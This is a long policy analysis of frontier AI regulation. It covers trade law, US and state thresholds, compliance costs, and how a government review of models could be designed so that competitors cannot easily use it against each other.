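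The agreement covers goods but not services, so it is unclear whether it applies to AI models. A model preinstalled on a phone is part of a good. A chatbot that runs on a server in Virginia and answers questions in Paris looks like a service, and downloaded weights could be either. In 1998, WTO members agreed not to charge duties on electronic transmissions, but they did not settle whether the transmissions were goods or services. In a 2009 case about Chinese restrictions on foreign media, the WTO's appeal judges treated the online distribution of music as a service.

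Services come under a different agreement, in which a country promises equal treatment only in the sectors it has listed, subject to any conditions in that list. The agreement also has exceptions for privacy, public morals and public order, which would help Europe defend its privacy rules and China defend its censorship. But these exceptions have limits. In the 2009 case, the United States didn't contest China's right to review content, but China lost because it hadn't shown that it needed to reserve the importing of films and publications for state-owned companies. A foreign developer could similarly argue that if Beijing is worried about a model's answers, it can test them whichever company made the model.

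Security is the largest exception. A government may take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests during war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each country judges this for itself. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a panel disagreed and held that it could check whether an emergency existed. Later panels rejected American security arguments for tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed, which in practice ended the matter, because the appeal body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019. Lawyers disagree about whether the security exception covers breaches of the agreement on technical barriers.

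These rules mostly don't cover the measures in dispute. The technical barriers agreement excludes what governments buy for their own use, so the DeepSeek order falls under a separate agreement on public purchasing, which China hasn't joined. Article 5 covers only checks that a government requires, so it doesn't apply to CAISI's published evaluations and arguably doesn't apply to the US review framework. Trade law is more useful here as a list of good practices than as a way to get a model onto the market.

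### American testers before British ones

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute did. Its reasons included security as well as nationality. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, according to Stan. He said this had been the policy with every new frontier model. Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and offered it only to some US organisations. It said it was working with the government to widen access.

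Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the institute's second setback in a month. Both companies had launched other models on 22 September, two days before news of the request came out. British testers could use a publicly released model like any other customer, but without the early access that makes pre-deployment testing worthwhile.

The security argument has some force, since every extra organisation with access to an unreleased model could leak it. But the institute had assessed Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI two months earlier, and the US government didn't publicly accuse the institute of carelessness.

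The request held back a foreign tester rather than a foreign developer, and its commercial cost would have fallen on American companies. If each country took 30 days, a developer that waited for both would wait 60 days if they tested in turn, compared with 30 if they tested at the same time. British law allows a developer to release its model before the British tests are finished, so it could avoid the second wait. Chinese open-weight developers would not wait for either country's tests.

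Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied for the October reversal. He said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The Straits Times described the change as a sign of a softer American approach to international safety work.

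### Did foreign customers go elsewhere?

Critics of the June restrictions expected them to drive foreigners to Chinese models. The order gave foreign customers an obvious reason to seek alternatives by cutting them off because of their nationality, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to Americans. Chinese models did spread in 2026, but that had begun much earlier. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025, by NIST's count, and the House committees opened their investigation of American companies using Chinese models two months before the shutdown. Most of those companies were not subject to the foreign-nationals rule and had chosen Chinese models for their price and flexibility.

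Publicity and low prices don't guarantee customers. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. To show that the restrictions made customers switch, a researcher would need to compare foreign and American customers of the same cloud service before and after 12 June. If foreigners switched to Chinese models faster than Americans did, nationality would be a plausible cause. No company has published such figures.

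Chinese suppliers also carry political risk. The House committees found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A customer can keep running weights it has already downloaded, but it can't be sure of getting the next version.

A government that distrusts both suppliers may want to build its own models. Narayan's remark suggests that the British government came to this view, at least in part. But calls for national AI systems were already prominent before 2026. The European Commission had announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres in February 2025, and Britain had set up a sovereign AI unit the same year. The American restrictions gave supporters of these projects a new example, although a country that follows their advice will then have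 a domestic developer to favour.

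## Which developers do the rules cover, and what does compliance cost them?

Three American states and the European Union publish their thresholds, while the US government keeps the threshold for its review classified. When thresholds are published, a developer can compare its computing use and revenue with the numbers in the law, which leaves officials less room to single out a company. The choice of numbers can still favour some developers over others.

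### What the four laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same threshold. All three laws put most of the burden on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

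*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reproduced in the legal database AGORA, places few requirements on smaller frontier developers. When they release a model, they must publish basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. They must also report serious safety incidents, and they must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce those risks. They must summarise their risk assessments at each release and regularly send the state a summary of the dangers from their internal use of their models.

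The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Its developer must then evaluate it for dangers, reduce them and protect the model from theft. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the EU requires disclosures to regulators, while California requires them to the public.

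| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027–28 | August 2025 |
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 for systemic risk |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
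| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Relief for small firms | Basic duties only | Basic duties only | Basic duties only | Simpler ways to comply |
| Permission needed before release | No | No | No | No |

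The fines for breaching the main duties in the three states apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident has broken the law, but the state attorney general can't use those provisions to fine it. In Europe, the fixed maximum fine of €15 million is harshest on small companies. A developer with a turnover of €50 million could in theory lose 30 per cent of it, although the European Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

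New York and Illinois come closest to requiring permission. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, according to the amended act on the New York State Senate's website. Neither state requires an official to approve it. A company that files late owes $1,000 a day, so a month's delay would cost about $30,000 on top of any unpaid fees. New York had opened registration by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

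Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the developer has met its duties and to examine its internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses its auditor, as bond issuers choose their rating agencies. But it can release a model before the audit is finished, so a slow auditor can't delay the release.

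Under these laws, an official could not delay a model's release just by taking longer to read the developer's documents. The European Commission can, however, restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. A competitor might file a complaint to try to provoke such an order, but the model would stay on sale until the Commission acted.

The state laws may not last in their present form. President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

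### A company that crosses $500 million

A revenue threshold protects entrants by postponing fixed costs until they have sales to pay for them. The first version of New York's law instead covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A well-funded start-up with no customers could have counted as a large developer under that version. Under the current one, it doesn't count as a large developer until its revenue passes $500 million, however much it has spent on training.

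Suppose a hypothetical company trains a model above 10^26 operations in 2027, with revenue of $450 million that year and $550 million in 2028. The laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so the company counts as small throughout 2028. On 1 January 2029 it becomes a large developer in all three states. It must then have a published framework and file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. From 1 April, 90 days later, it must also hire an auditor for Illinois. The company can foresee these duties months ahead, so they are much less disruptive than an unexpected request from a government tester.

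Suppose a developer whose revenue passes $500 million takes on new duties that cost $3 million a year: $2 million for eight employees, $700,000 for the auditor, and $300,000 for lawyers and fees. If half of every extra dollar of sales is profit, it needs another $6 million in sales to recover the cost. A company with revenue of $502 million would therefore have made more money by stopping at $500 million, but one with $550 million would have earned far more than enough to cover the cost.

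The same threshold would matter far more if crossing it also meant waiting 30 days for permission to release a model. If all the company's sales depended on the new model, a 30-day wait at annual sales of $500 million would cost it about $41 million in sales and $20.5 million in profit. After also paying the $3 million in compliance costs, the company would need about $47 million in extra sales to be better off than if it had stayed at the threshold.

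Some companies appear to have limited their growth to avoid regulation before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American public companies to have outside auditors check their financial controls, but regulators postponed the requirement for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares. In 2009, the accounting researchers Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found that some of those companies invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, apparently to stay small. An AI developer adding $100 million in sales a year has little reason to limit its growth to save $3 million on compliance. It might, however, stay under a threshold by delaying a contract from December to January or stopping a training run just short of 10^26 operations.

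The $500 million threshold has also become much smaller relative to Anthropic's sales since California adopted it. In August 2025, a month before SB 53 became law, those sales were running at more than $5 billion a year, so the threshold was about a tenth of them. A year later they were running at $65 billion, and the threshold was less than a hundredth. None of the three laws adjusts the figure automatically, so companies will increasingly take on the full duties long before they can match the leaders, although a company with half a billion dollars in sales still has substantial resources.

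A developer's ownership can cost it the protection even while its own revenue is below $500 million. The law firm Steptoe warns in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that a developer's affiliates could include major investors, whose revenue would then count towards the threshold. But the statute defines an affiliate by control, so a minority investment like Amazon's in Anthropic would not normally make the investor an affiliate. A start-up that sold itself to a big company would lose the protection the next time revenue was counted.

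The way New York and Illinois divide their administrative costs among large developers could also favour the biggest companies. Each developer pays a "pro rata" share, but neither law specifies whether that means in proportion to revenue, number of models or something else. If ten companies split a $10 million bill equally, each pays $1 million, whether it has sales of $550 million or $65 billion. Dividing the bill by revenue would remove this advantage.

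### Companies that adapt another developer's model

Many companies that use AI start with another developer's model and train it further for a particular purpose. If the rules counted the original training as theirs, a hospital software company could qualify as a frontier developer after fine-tuning an open-weight model for a weekend.

The state laws count the computing power used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ...". Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers. The law firm Davis Polk also reads the threshold as including later training of an earlier model. This could mean that anyone who modifies a large model must count the computing power originally used to train it.

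However, California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. If the hospital software company spends 10^23 operations adapting a model that took 2 × 10^26 to build, it has contributed 0.05 per cent of the original amount and, on the most natural reading, isn't a frontier developer. Illinois's definition is less clear, because it refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" but doesn't specify who must have supplied the power. Illinois could easily settle this by issuing official guidance.

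Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, its duties are limited to the modification. The threshold exempts nearly all companies that adapt models, though it might also exempt a small change that removes a model's safeguards.

The first version of New York's law also covered models distilled from a larger model if they cost more than $5 million in computing, according to JD Supra. The legislature dropped this provision when it adopted California's definitions. The change exempts some challengers, but a distilled model may have many of the larger model's dangerous abilities at a fraction of the compute.

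### Do the compute thresholds reach the leading models?

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that the most dangerous models take the most computing power to train. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a strong reason to doubt this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on X and added that many of the models used far fewer.

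The state laws count the later stages of training as well as the first, so Anthropic's figure can be compared with the threshold only if it includes them. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. On that account, most of the year's Claude models fell below the threshold in all three states.

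The laws may still cover Anthropic. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold, and a commenter on backslashN's post guessed that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 exceeded it. But the main duties apply only to frontier models. If a Claude model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to publish a risk assessment when it releases that model, however capable it is. Anthropic may still publish one voluntarily.

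Efficient training could even give an incumbent an advantage. Suppose a leading developer's training is three times as efficient as an entrant's, the same commenter's guess at the recent improvement. If the leader builds a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, the entrant needs 2.4 × 10^26 to match it. The rules would then cover only the entrant's model. For now the harm to the entrant is small, because with revenue below $500 million it has only the basic duties. The advantage would be serious if models above the same threshold needed approval.

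The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations probably catches more of these models. The Commission's guidelines also count computing used to generate artificial training data, which the state laws don't mention. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. This flexibility makes the European rule less likely to become outdated, but it also gives officials more discretion than a fixed threshold would.

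From 1 January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the numbers in them. It has to consider whether a developer could tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders could verify that. The legislature would still have to act on the recommendations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies to cover among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. One of Ziosi's co-writers has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people the state and AI companies have to choose from, but they don't show that the advice was biased.

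Some developers have suggested measuring models by something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Loss reflects improvements in technique that a count of operations misses, but it doesn't reflect the dangerous skills that reinforcement learning can add later. Kaplan, responding to Pachocki, warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A regulator would also need every developer to measure loss on the same text.

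### What compliance costs

None of the three state laws includes an estimate of what a developer will spend to comply. No reliable figure exists for an Illinois audit because the first audits are more than a year away. The available estimates are for related activities, and each leaves out something important.

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that meeting its proposed rules would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000–7,500. The total is 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. High-risk systems include those used to screen job applicants. The assessment doesn't cover general-purpose models, because legislators added the rules for them later.

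The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, whose funders include technology companies, published a much higher estimate that a business with a turnover of €10 million could spend up to €400,000, or 4 per cent of turnover, on compliance for a high-risk system. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, which had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures, replied that most of this cost came from setting up a quality management system from scratch. Many businesses already have one. Leading AI developers with established safety procedures have a similar advantage over newcomers, so the higher estimate may be more realistic for newcomers.

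The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is again the closest comparison for audits. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that companies paid a median of $219,000 (13 per cent) more in audit fees in the year they lost their exemption from the act's outside check of financial controls. Accountants had been doing such checks for two decades, whereas the first AI safety auditors will have to invent much of their method and will probably charge developers for that work.

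Running standard tests can be cheap. In 2025 researchers led by a team at Princeton University ran AI agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine sets of tasks, for about $40,000. That sum covers model usage but not the staff who wrote and checked the tests. It also excludes the most expensive kind of safety work, in which specialists work for weeks to get a model to help with a weapon or to break through its safeguards. Developers rarely publish what they spend on this work.

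To compare these sums with the cost of training, suppose a developer rents chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, at $2 an hour:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

The final training run then costs about $140 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. The table applies each estimate to the invented company with $550 million in revenue and to a developer with Anthropic's $65 billion in sales and an assumed $1 billion training run. It converts euros at $1.15.

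| Estimate | Share of $550 million revenue | Share of $140 million training run | Share of $65 billion revenue | Share of $1 billion training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton-led tests, $40,000 | 0.007% | 0.03% | 0.00006% | 0.004% |
| Rise in audit fees, $219,000 | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.0003% | 0.02% |
| High-risk system, $460,000 | 0.08% | 0.33% | 0.0007% | 0.05% |
| Invented compliance budget, $3 million | 0.55% | 2.1% | 0.005% | 0.3% |

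The larger developer would spend more in practice, because it releases more models and has more to audit. If it spent $30 million, ten times as much, that would still be 0.05 per cent of its revenue, a twelfth of the smaller company's share. This supports critics who say compliance costs fall more heavily on smaller companies. But a company that can pay $140 million for one training run is unlikely to stop developing models because of another $3 million.

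The shared definitions also save money, because a developer can use one framework in all three states with minor changes. Each state can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would accept federal rules in place of its whole act only if they also required comparable independent audits.

### Dangerous models below the thresholds

A pathogen is equally dangerous whether a start-up's model or Google's helped design it. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need further laws.

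DeepSeek V3, which the company published in December 2024, shows how far below the thresholds a capable model can be. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters that are active at a time by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

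DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the compute needed to meet the American threshold and a third of that needed to meet the European one. The company built its R1 model on V3, and CAISI's tests later showed that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak. Changing the $500 million threshold would not bring such a model under the state laws, because its training compute is too low.

But the state laws don't provide for government review of any model before release. An exemption leaves the public without a published risk assessment and, in Illinois, without an audit. Those losses matter, but they would be greater if the large developers' models had to pass a safety test. The leading developers also usually reach a dangerous capability first, so their disclosures can warn others before cheaper models catch up. That warning might come about eight months ahead, going by CAISI's estimate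 of the gap for DeepSeek V4.

The warning helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare. It also doesn't help if a small developer reaches a new danger first, perhaps by specialising in biology. Applying the full duties to everyone would be expensive, because the same $3 million budget would take 15 per cent of the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in sales. The case for exempting small firms is therefore fairly strong while the duties consist of disclosure and audits. It would be much weaker for a compulsory test of dangerous capabilities, because an exempt start-up could then sell a model without the one check meant to keep dangerous models off the market.

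## How can a review be designed so that it is hard to turn against competitors?

If a government makes a test of dangerous capabilities compulsory, the rules for running it will largely determine how easily a company can use the test to delay a competitor. Voluntary reviews need much the same rules. But each rule has a drawback, and some rules that protect new entrants could also help a dangerous model reach the market.

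### Published criteria and equal guidance

A developer first needs to know whether the review covers its model. If the criteria are secret, an official can stretch them to cover one company's model, or add a test for that company alone, without outsiders noticing. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether officials will review the model. Its example is export controls on encryption, for which the government published limits on key length but kept its assessment methods classified.

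A review of AI models could similarly publish the tasks that worry officials, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, and the success rate that counts as dangerous. The test problems would stay secret. Attackers would learn something about what the government fears, but they can probably guess most of it. The greater risk to safety is that a developer could aim just below the published threshold, or stay below it and add abilities later through cheap training. De Mooy would therefore use a public number only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

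Those tests bring back some discretion. An official who wanted to favour an incumbent could choose a neutral-sounding criterion that only one kind of developer will fail, such as a duty to monitor users, which open-weight developers can't meet. This is harder if the agency has to publish its drafts for comment and apply each new test to incumbents' next models too, as the FCC did with telephones. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would make the Commerce Department take public comments on all its rules for AI developers.

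Criteria always leave questions open, and a developer that knows the testers can ask them. The agency can reduce this advantage by answering in writing and publishing the answers, without company names, within a week. Officials will answer more cautiously, and they will have to withhold anything that would help someone cheat on a test. The rule also can't control what testers say in private conversations or what a former tester tells a new employer.

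Customers who want early access also need guidance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A small water company could then show that it qualified, even if no developer had thought to invite it.

### The deadline

A fixed deadline prevents a reviewer from delaying a model by doing nothing, but it achieves little if the reviewer can stop the clock at will. The clock should stop only while the reviewer waits for something it has requested from the developer, and after the first ten days it should ask only about matters raised by new test results. The reviewer could still invent a reason for a late question, so it should record in the file which result prompted the question. It could also avoid the deadline by never accepting a submission as complete,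 so the rules could give it three days to list everything missing and then start the clock.

The default outcome when time runs out matters even more. De Mooy recommends release by default, so that the government would have to invoke a legal power and give its reasons to keep a model off the market after that. This protects entrants from an agency that stalls, but it can lead to corrosive capture. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identified this problem in a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Developers could go ahead if CAISI didn't finish in time, so the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

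Suppose an agency has three teams, each of which can complete one review in 30 days, and a model is approved automatically if its review misses the deadline. If six developers submit models in the same month, three models will reach the public untested. Developers would then have reason to submit when the agency is busy, send large amounts of data just before the deadline, and lobby for a small agency budget. They could weaken the review without persuading any tester to be lenient. If late reviews led to automatic refusal instead, the same shortage would let officials choose which three companies to keep off the market.

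A better default would depend on which tests remain unfinished. The agency could publish a short list of critical tests, such as whether a model helps users make biological weapons. At the deadline, a developer could release any model that had passed all of them, even if other work remained. If a critical test was unfinished, a named official could grant one ten-day extension and publish the reasons. The extension might also reduce the kind of last-minute rush that seems to have harmed some FDA decisions. After that, a closed model could be released under careful monitoring, because its developer can withdraw it, but an open-weight model would have to wait for the critical tests. This is harsher on open-weight developers, so the agency could compensate by testing their models first whenever there was a queue.

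### Contacts with competitors

Competitors may call the agency during a review. The agency could log every contact a company makes about another company's model, recording who called, whom they spoke to and what they asked for. That model's developer could see the entry at once, and the public could see it after the decision. Such a log would have identified the five or more companies that called officials before the Fable 5 shutdown. It would also reveal a developer's own efforts to get a test dropped.

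Some companies may keep quiet about a danger if they know the log will name them. Others will avoid the log by going through a trade association, an investor or a friendly think tank, or by calling the White House instead of the agency. The duty to log contacts should therefore cover political officials, and anyone who contacts them or the agency on a company's behalf should have to name the company. A log still can't record a conversation that both sides choose to hide, although proof that they hid one would be better evidence of intent than most critics of capture have.

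### Findings, appeals and statistics

De Mooy would allow a review to end in only five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to get more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Officials would have to give written reasons based on published standards. These rules would prevent a reviewer from leaving a model "under consideration" for months. They would also help the next developer, which learned little from how the Fable 5 shutdown ended. According to the Atlantic Council article on that episode, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, but the two sides negotiated these terms in private.

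Written reasons can reveal how to get past a model's safeguards, so some of them will have to be secret. Secrecy puts small companies at a disadvantage, because an incumbent probably employs people with security clearances and a start-up may not. The government could provide a cleared lawyer to argue for any developer that has no cleared staff. Reviewers may also use stock phrases in their reasons, which an appeal body can discourage by sending those reasons back.

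The appeal should go to an authority outside the agency and take days rather than years. A restriction normally has to remain in force during the appeal, since a dangerous model could cause harm in that time. But large developers have more lawyers and could use appeals to wear down the testers. Testers who think their superiors have been too lenient should have the same right of appeal as the developer, a right the FAA's engineers lacked on the 737 MAX.

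De Mooy also wants yearly public figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. She argues that classification should protect technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. With only 10 or 20 reviews a year, averages will reveal little, so after each model's release the agency should publish the dates of its review and any pauses. It should also list the tests it waived, because waiting times alone would make a careless agency look efficient. Officials might still make reviews look shorter by moving the official start date, or publish nothing. De Mooy suggests that a failure to report should trigger a notice to an inspector general or Congress and, if it continues, a vote on whether to keep the programme.

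### When a competitor reports a danger

A competitor can report a real fault, as Mylan and Amazon did, so a review should make such reports easy to submit and hard to misuse.

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to introduce. The agency could require a company that reports a weakness to declare whether it sells a competing model, when it found the weakness, whether it told the developer and what it wants the agency to do. American law already requires drug companies to make some similar declarations when they petition the FDA. But a declaration doesn't show whether the report is true, and it may lead an official to dismiss a real danger because a rival reported it.

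An employee who fears dismissal has a much stronger claim to anonymity than a company with a product to sell. But the FRONTIER Act would let any developer or member of the public report a serious safety incident in confidence, and it doesn't require them to declare an interest. The Commerce Department could add that requirement by regulation, because the bill allows it to ask for further information.

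The agency can find out whether a report is true by having its own testers repeat the attack, preferably without knowing who reported it. If two testers spend three days on each report, 20 reports a month would keep six people busy full time, and a group of incumbents could easily send that many. The agency can limit this burden by accepting only reports that include steps its testers can repeat.

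Testing competitors' models for the same weakness shows whether there is a reason to treat one developer differently. It also discourages frivolous complaints, because a company that complains exposes its own model to the test. However, two models with the same weakness may not be equally dangerous. An attacker who gets past the safeguards of a more capable model can do more with it, so testers should compare what the attacker achieves as well as how often the method works. If every model fails badly, the agency may need to restrict them all rather than excuse each developer because its competitors have the same problem.

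Penalties are the hardest tool to use well, because a fine large enough to deter competitors can also deter honest reporters. In the earlier example, a company could expect to profit from spending $100,000 on a report if it had more than a 5 per cent chance of winning a 30-day pause worth $2 million. If the review continues while testers check the report, and the rules allow at most five extra days, success is worth only about $333,000 and the chance must exceed 30 per cent. A company certain of getting the five days would still make about $233,000. If the agency could prove bad faith in one case out of ten, the fine would have to exceed $2.3 million to remove that profit. But a small security firm that feared a 1 per cent chance of being fined by mistake would then face an expected cost of $23,000 for a report that earned it nothing.

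Limiting the delay a complaint can cause discourages weak complaints more than a large fine does, and it doesn't frighten honest people. Penalties should apply only to invented results and hidden interests, which are easier to prove than a bad motive.

### A complaint on day 20

To see how these rules would work together, suppose an entrant submits a closed model to a mandatory 30-day review and an incumbent complains on day 20.

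| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The entrant submits a complete file, and the clock starts. |
| 6 | Testers ask for a version without safeguards. The clock stops for two days, which moves the deadline to day 32. |
| 18 | The model passes the critical tests. |
| 20 | The incumbent reports a way past the safeguards. It declares that it sells a competing model, found the method on day 9 in the entrant's older model and did not tell the entrant. |
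| 21 | The agency logs the report and sends it to the entrant. The clock keeps running. |
| 25 | Two other testers, who don't know who complained, finish trying the method on three developers' models. |
| 29 | The entrant delivers a fix, and the testers repeat the attack. |
| 32 | The agency publishes its decision. |

The testers send 50 harmful requests to each model. The method works 30 times on the entrant's new model, 26 times on the incumbent's and 28 times on a third developer's. The gap of eight percentage points between entrant and incumbent is smaller than its standard error of about ten points, so it could easily be due to chance. If the three models are also about equally capable, delaying only the entrant's would protect nobody, since attackers could use either of the others.

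After the entrant's fix, the method works only twice. The agency approves the release on day 32 and gives the other two developers a deadline to fix the same weakness. The complaint has made all three models safer without delaying the entrant. The incumbent's 11 days of silence look suspicious, although it may have been checking its results. The silence belongs in the contact log, where a pattern might appear over several reviews.

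Suppose the method had worked 30 times on the entrant's model but only three times on the incumbent's. The gap of 54 percentage points would be about seven times its standard error. If the entrant's fix had also failed, the agency should have held the model back, even though this would have rewarded a self-interested complaint.

Automatic approval on day 32 could have made the review too lenient if the agency had no spare testers. Suppose it had not finished the biology tests by day 20 and had to move two people off them to check the complaint. The model could then have gone on sale before anyone knew whether it helped people make biological weapons. Under such a rule, a developer might welcome a complaint, or get a friend to send one, to use up the testers' time. The agency therefore needs separate staff for outside reports.

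### Who pays, who appoints and who sets the standard

These rules also depend on who carries out the review. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage regulator, which is funded by brokerage firms and supervised by the SEC. Nine days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raised five questions about such a body. Three apply to any reviewer: whether it is independent, has guaranteed access to models and produces meaningful measurements.

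| Reviewer | Who pays | Who appoints it | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency, such as CAISI | Taxpayers, or developers through compulsory fees | The government | The agency |
| Security agencies, as under Executive Order 14409 | Taxpayers | The president | The NSA and other agencies, in secret |
| Federally funded research centres | The Defense Department | The Defense Department | Government agencies, with the centres as outside assessors |
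| Licensed evaluators, as in the FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The Commerce Department sets minimum rules; evaluators propose methods |
| Industry-funded body, as Hassabis proposed | Mostly developers | Not settled | The body, at first in consultation with developers |

A civilian agency doesn't need developers' money, but Congress can underfund it, and CAISI's parent department also promotes American AI. The Atlantic Council article still proposes CAISI as the lead reviewer. The Commerce Department's export-control office could then restrict a model only after CAISI issued a written finding. The article also notes that CAISI is short of money and lacks a confirmed director, and that companies may stop sharing information with it if that information can lead to a restriction. Guaranteed access would solve the information-sharing problem but would require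 a new law. *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) discusses Frazier and Ball's alternative proposal for voluntary tests by CAISI.

Security agencies know more about attackers and can keep dangerous results secret, but the same secrecy would conceal favouritism or a lenient decision. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director controls both the standard and which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The centres' agreements with the government restrict their other work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, but the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff.

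These centres would be independent of AI companies but not of the Pentagon, which spent much of 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic. A different department could sponsor them. A Senate bill described in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers would have to comply with the programme to deploy any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date gives opponents a chance to end a programme, whether it has been captured or is a good one that developers dislike.

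Licensed evaluators compete for work, which may shorten queues and encourage better tests, but also lets a developer choose the most lenient one, as bond issuers could with rating agencies. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an evaluator that the Commerce Department had licensed as independent of the industry. The evaluator would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't ask for a more favourable version first. The department could order another assessment to check the results. It would also have to withdraw an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

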